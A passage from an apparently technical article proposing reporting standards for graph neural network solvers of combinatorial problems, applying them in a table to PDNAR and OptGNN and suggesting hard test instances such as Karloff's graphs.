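The other six items are inferences from the proofs, attacks and test results described so far, rather than established guidance:

4. One sentence on which guarantee holds and for what. A theorem may cover only an ideal setting of the weights, the trained network itself, or a system that combines the network with a classical solver. These differ greatly in what they promise a user.
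5. The worst result and upper quantiles, such as the ratio that only 1 percent of instances exceed. With 299 independent tests, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one falls in the worst 1 percent.
6. The number of tests and the failure rate they leave open. After eight tests without a failure, the number of graphs per setting in the independent set comparison, the rate could still be 31 percent.
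7. An adversarial search and its budget. The budget includes the permitted edits and the number of times the search ran the solver. Without it, readers can't tell whether a solver withstood a serious attack or a few random changes.
8. Results on known bad instances for the imitated algorithm. A single small family of graphs can reveal whether the network has learned to avoid the algorithm's failures or has inherited them.
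9. The rates of repair and fallback. If a classical routine fixes or replaces many of a network's solutions, the reported quality belongs partly to that routine. FrontierCO already counts invalid solutions as failures, but repaired solutions can look like successes.

Some of these items take almost no extra work, since anyone who has computed a mean ratio already has the largest ratio and the number of tests. An adversarial search takes more work, but general methods such as ROCO need only the solver's output.

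### What the two main papers report

The table applies the list to PDNAR, the network that imitates the primal–dual algorithm, and to OptGNN, which builds on semidefinite relaxations. The OptGNN entries describe the main text of the paper by Yau and colleagues.

| Item | PDNAR | OptGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum or bound | Mostly the ratio to the imitated algorithm; the ratio to the optimum on RB graphs | The ratio to the optimum for vertex cover; Gurobi's or the best known cuts for Max-Cut; dual bounds on small graphs |
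| Equal time | Gurobi with limits of 1 and 2 seconds, but no time for the network on the same graphs | Gurobi with several short limits, beside the network's own times |
| Other sizes and types | Graphs up to 64 times larger; several other families | Other graph families; the GSET collection |
| Guarantee and what it covers | Proved for one setting of the weights; an appendix concedes that trained networks may lose it | Proved for a much larger network; a paragraph explains that the networks used in practice differ |
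| Worst result and quantiles | None | None |
| Number of tests and failure rate | 100 graphs per test set, 10 seeds; no failure rate | Neither |
| Adversarial search | None | None |
| Known bad instances | None | None |
| Repair and fallback | No uncovered edges on graphs with 500 to 750 vertices | Max-Cut needs no repair; no rate for vertex cover |

Both papers report typical performance well. The gaps are mostly in reporting how badly the solver can fail. He and Vitercik could fill one of them by publishing the largest ratio from their existing runs on the RB graphs.

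An evaluation could also test PDNAR on a graph of separate edges whose ends all have weight 1, where the primal–dual algorithm has a ratio of exactly 2. The network cannot distinguish the two ends of an edge, so it must choose both, for a ratio of 2, or neither, which leaves the edge to the repair rule. The PDNAR experiments could hardly have revealed this, because exact ties were very unlikely with vertex weights drawn at random between 0 and 1.

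In the 1990s, Howard Karloff constructed graphs on which the Goemans–Williamson algorithm's expected cut is barely more than 0.878 times the best. Running OptGNN on these graphs would show whether training finds vectors that round better than the relaxation's own optimum. It would also show whether the cuts fall below 0.878 times the best, which could happen if the network's vectors reach a poor objective value.

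An accurate sentence about PDNAR's guarantee might read: "Some weights achieve the primal–dual algorithm's factor, but nobody has proved a bound for the trained weights." For OptGNN on Max-Cut, it might read: "The expected cut is at least 0.878 times the objective value of the network's vectors, but nobody has proved how low that value can be."
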